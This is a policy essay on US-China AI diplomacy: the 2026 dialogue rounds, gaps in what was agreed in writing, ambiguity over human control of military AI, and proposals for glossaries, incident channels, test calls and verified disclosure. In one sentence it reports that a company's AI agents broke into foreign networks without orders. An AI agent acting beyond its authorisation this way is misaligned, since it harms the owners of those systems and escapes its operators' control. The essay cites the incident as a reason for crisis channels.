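The US and Chinese governments held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes as a "setting up the table" meeting. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent described its aim as a protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state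 actors.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round of the dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations, a setting better suited to discussing chips than weapons. Xi then visited Washington, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two sides agreed. The two sides met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

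| Meeting | In writing | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November | Agenda and participants |
| | A channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers and how quickly |
| | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | A date |
| Shenzhen, November | The two sides will draw up an action plan for a stable relationship | What it will include on AI |
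| | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, in the Chinese account | Whether this binds either side |
| | Nothing on humans in military decisions | What Bessent says the leaders agreed |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes the plan for a stable relationship, and Xinhua's Russian-language account includes Xi's remark about human control. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place.

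The agreement on military AI rests on Bessent's word. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. In one interview, Bessent described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might not. An officer who approves 500 targets in a minute because software chose them would also count as "involved". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

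In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already made a narrower but firmer promise when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their published accounts.

### Making indicators less provocative

Shared definitions are the easiest improvement to make. The September texts show the need for them, because Washington and Beijing used different names for the same dialogue. The American version calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese version says "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, an American agency could announce a "super intelligence programme"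 that schedules lorries, and a Chinese analyst might report it as a bid for superintelligence. A short glossary in both languages, with an agreed test for each term, would prevent some of these errors, but it would not resolve disputes in which the two sides understand each other and want different things.

An incident channel could help if a company's AI agents broke into foreign networks without orders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. But a message saying "this was an accident" is not very informative, because an attacker might send it too. Suppose Beijing gives an accident a 20 percent chance. If an innocent government would send the message with probability 0.9 and an attacker with probability 0.6, Beijing's estimate should rise only to 27 percent. If Beijing received activity logs that an innocent government would share with probability 0.7 and an attacker with probability 0.1, its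 estimate should rise to 64 percent. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on which records to exchange.

Crisis hotlines also need people who will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the case for regular contact in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Monthly test calls about minor incidents would also show each side how quickly the other responds.

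Verified disclosure could do more but would require more from both sides. American and Chinese testers could run the same private tests on each other's released models and compare results. China already allows a version of this, since outsiders can download and examine its open-weight models. American companies keep their strongest models private, so Beijing has to guess more about them. Testing unreleased models would help most, but it would reveal the size of any lead and might encourage the side that was behind to speed up. A list of data centres would reassure a rival that wanted stability but give targets to one planning sabotage.

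Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, suggest making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that required distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Outsiders could then recognise military preparations more easily, but a state could still copy a civilian model onto a military network. Even safety co-operation can expose secrets. Hatz cites research which found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took a high degree of trust. She also reports a view that Moscow rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing would probably respond similarly to a disclosure scheme that froze the current American lead in AI.

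The ministry can make some of its precautions less alarming without any agreement. It keeps its exact trigger levels secret, because a rival that knew them could stay just below them or set them off deliberately. But it announces the network-defence contracts and publishes a clause that bars the supplier from developing attack tools and lets an outside auditor check compliance. A country preparing to attack would be less willing to accept that clause, so Chinese planners have a reason to believe it.
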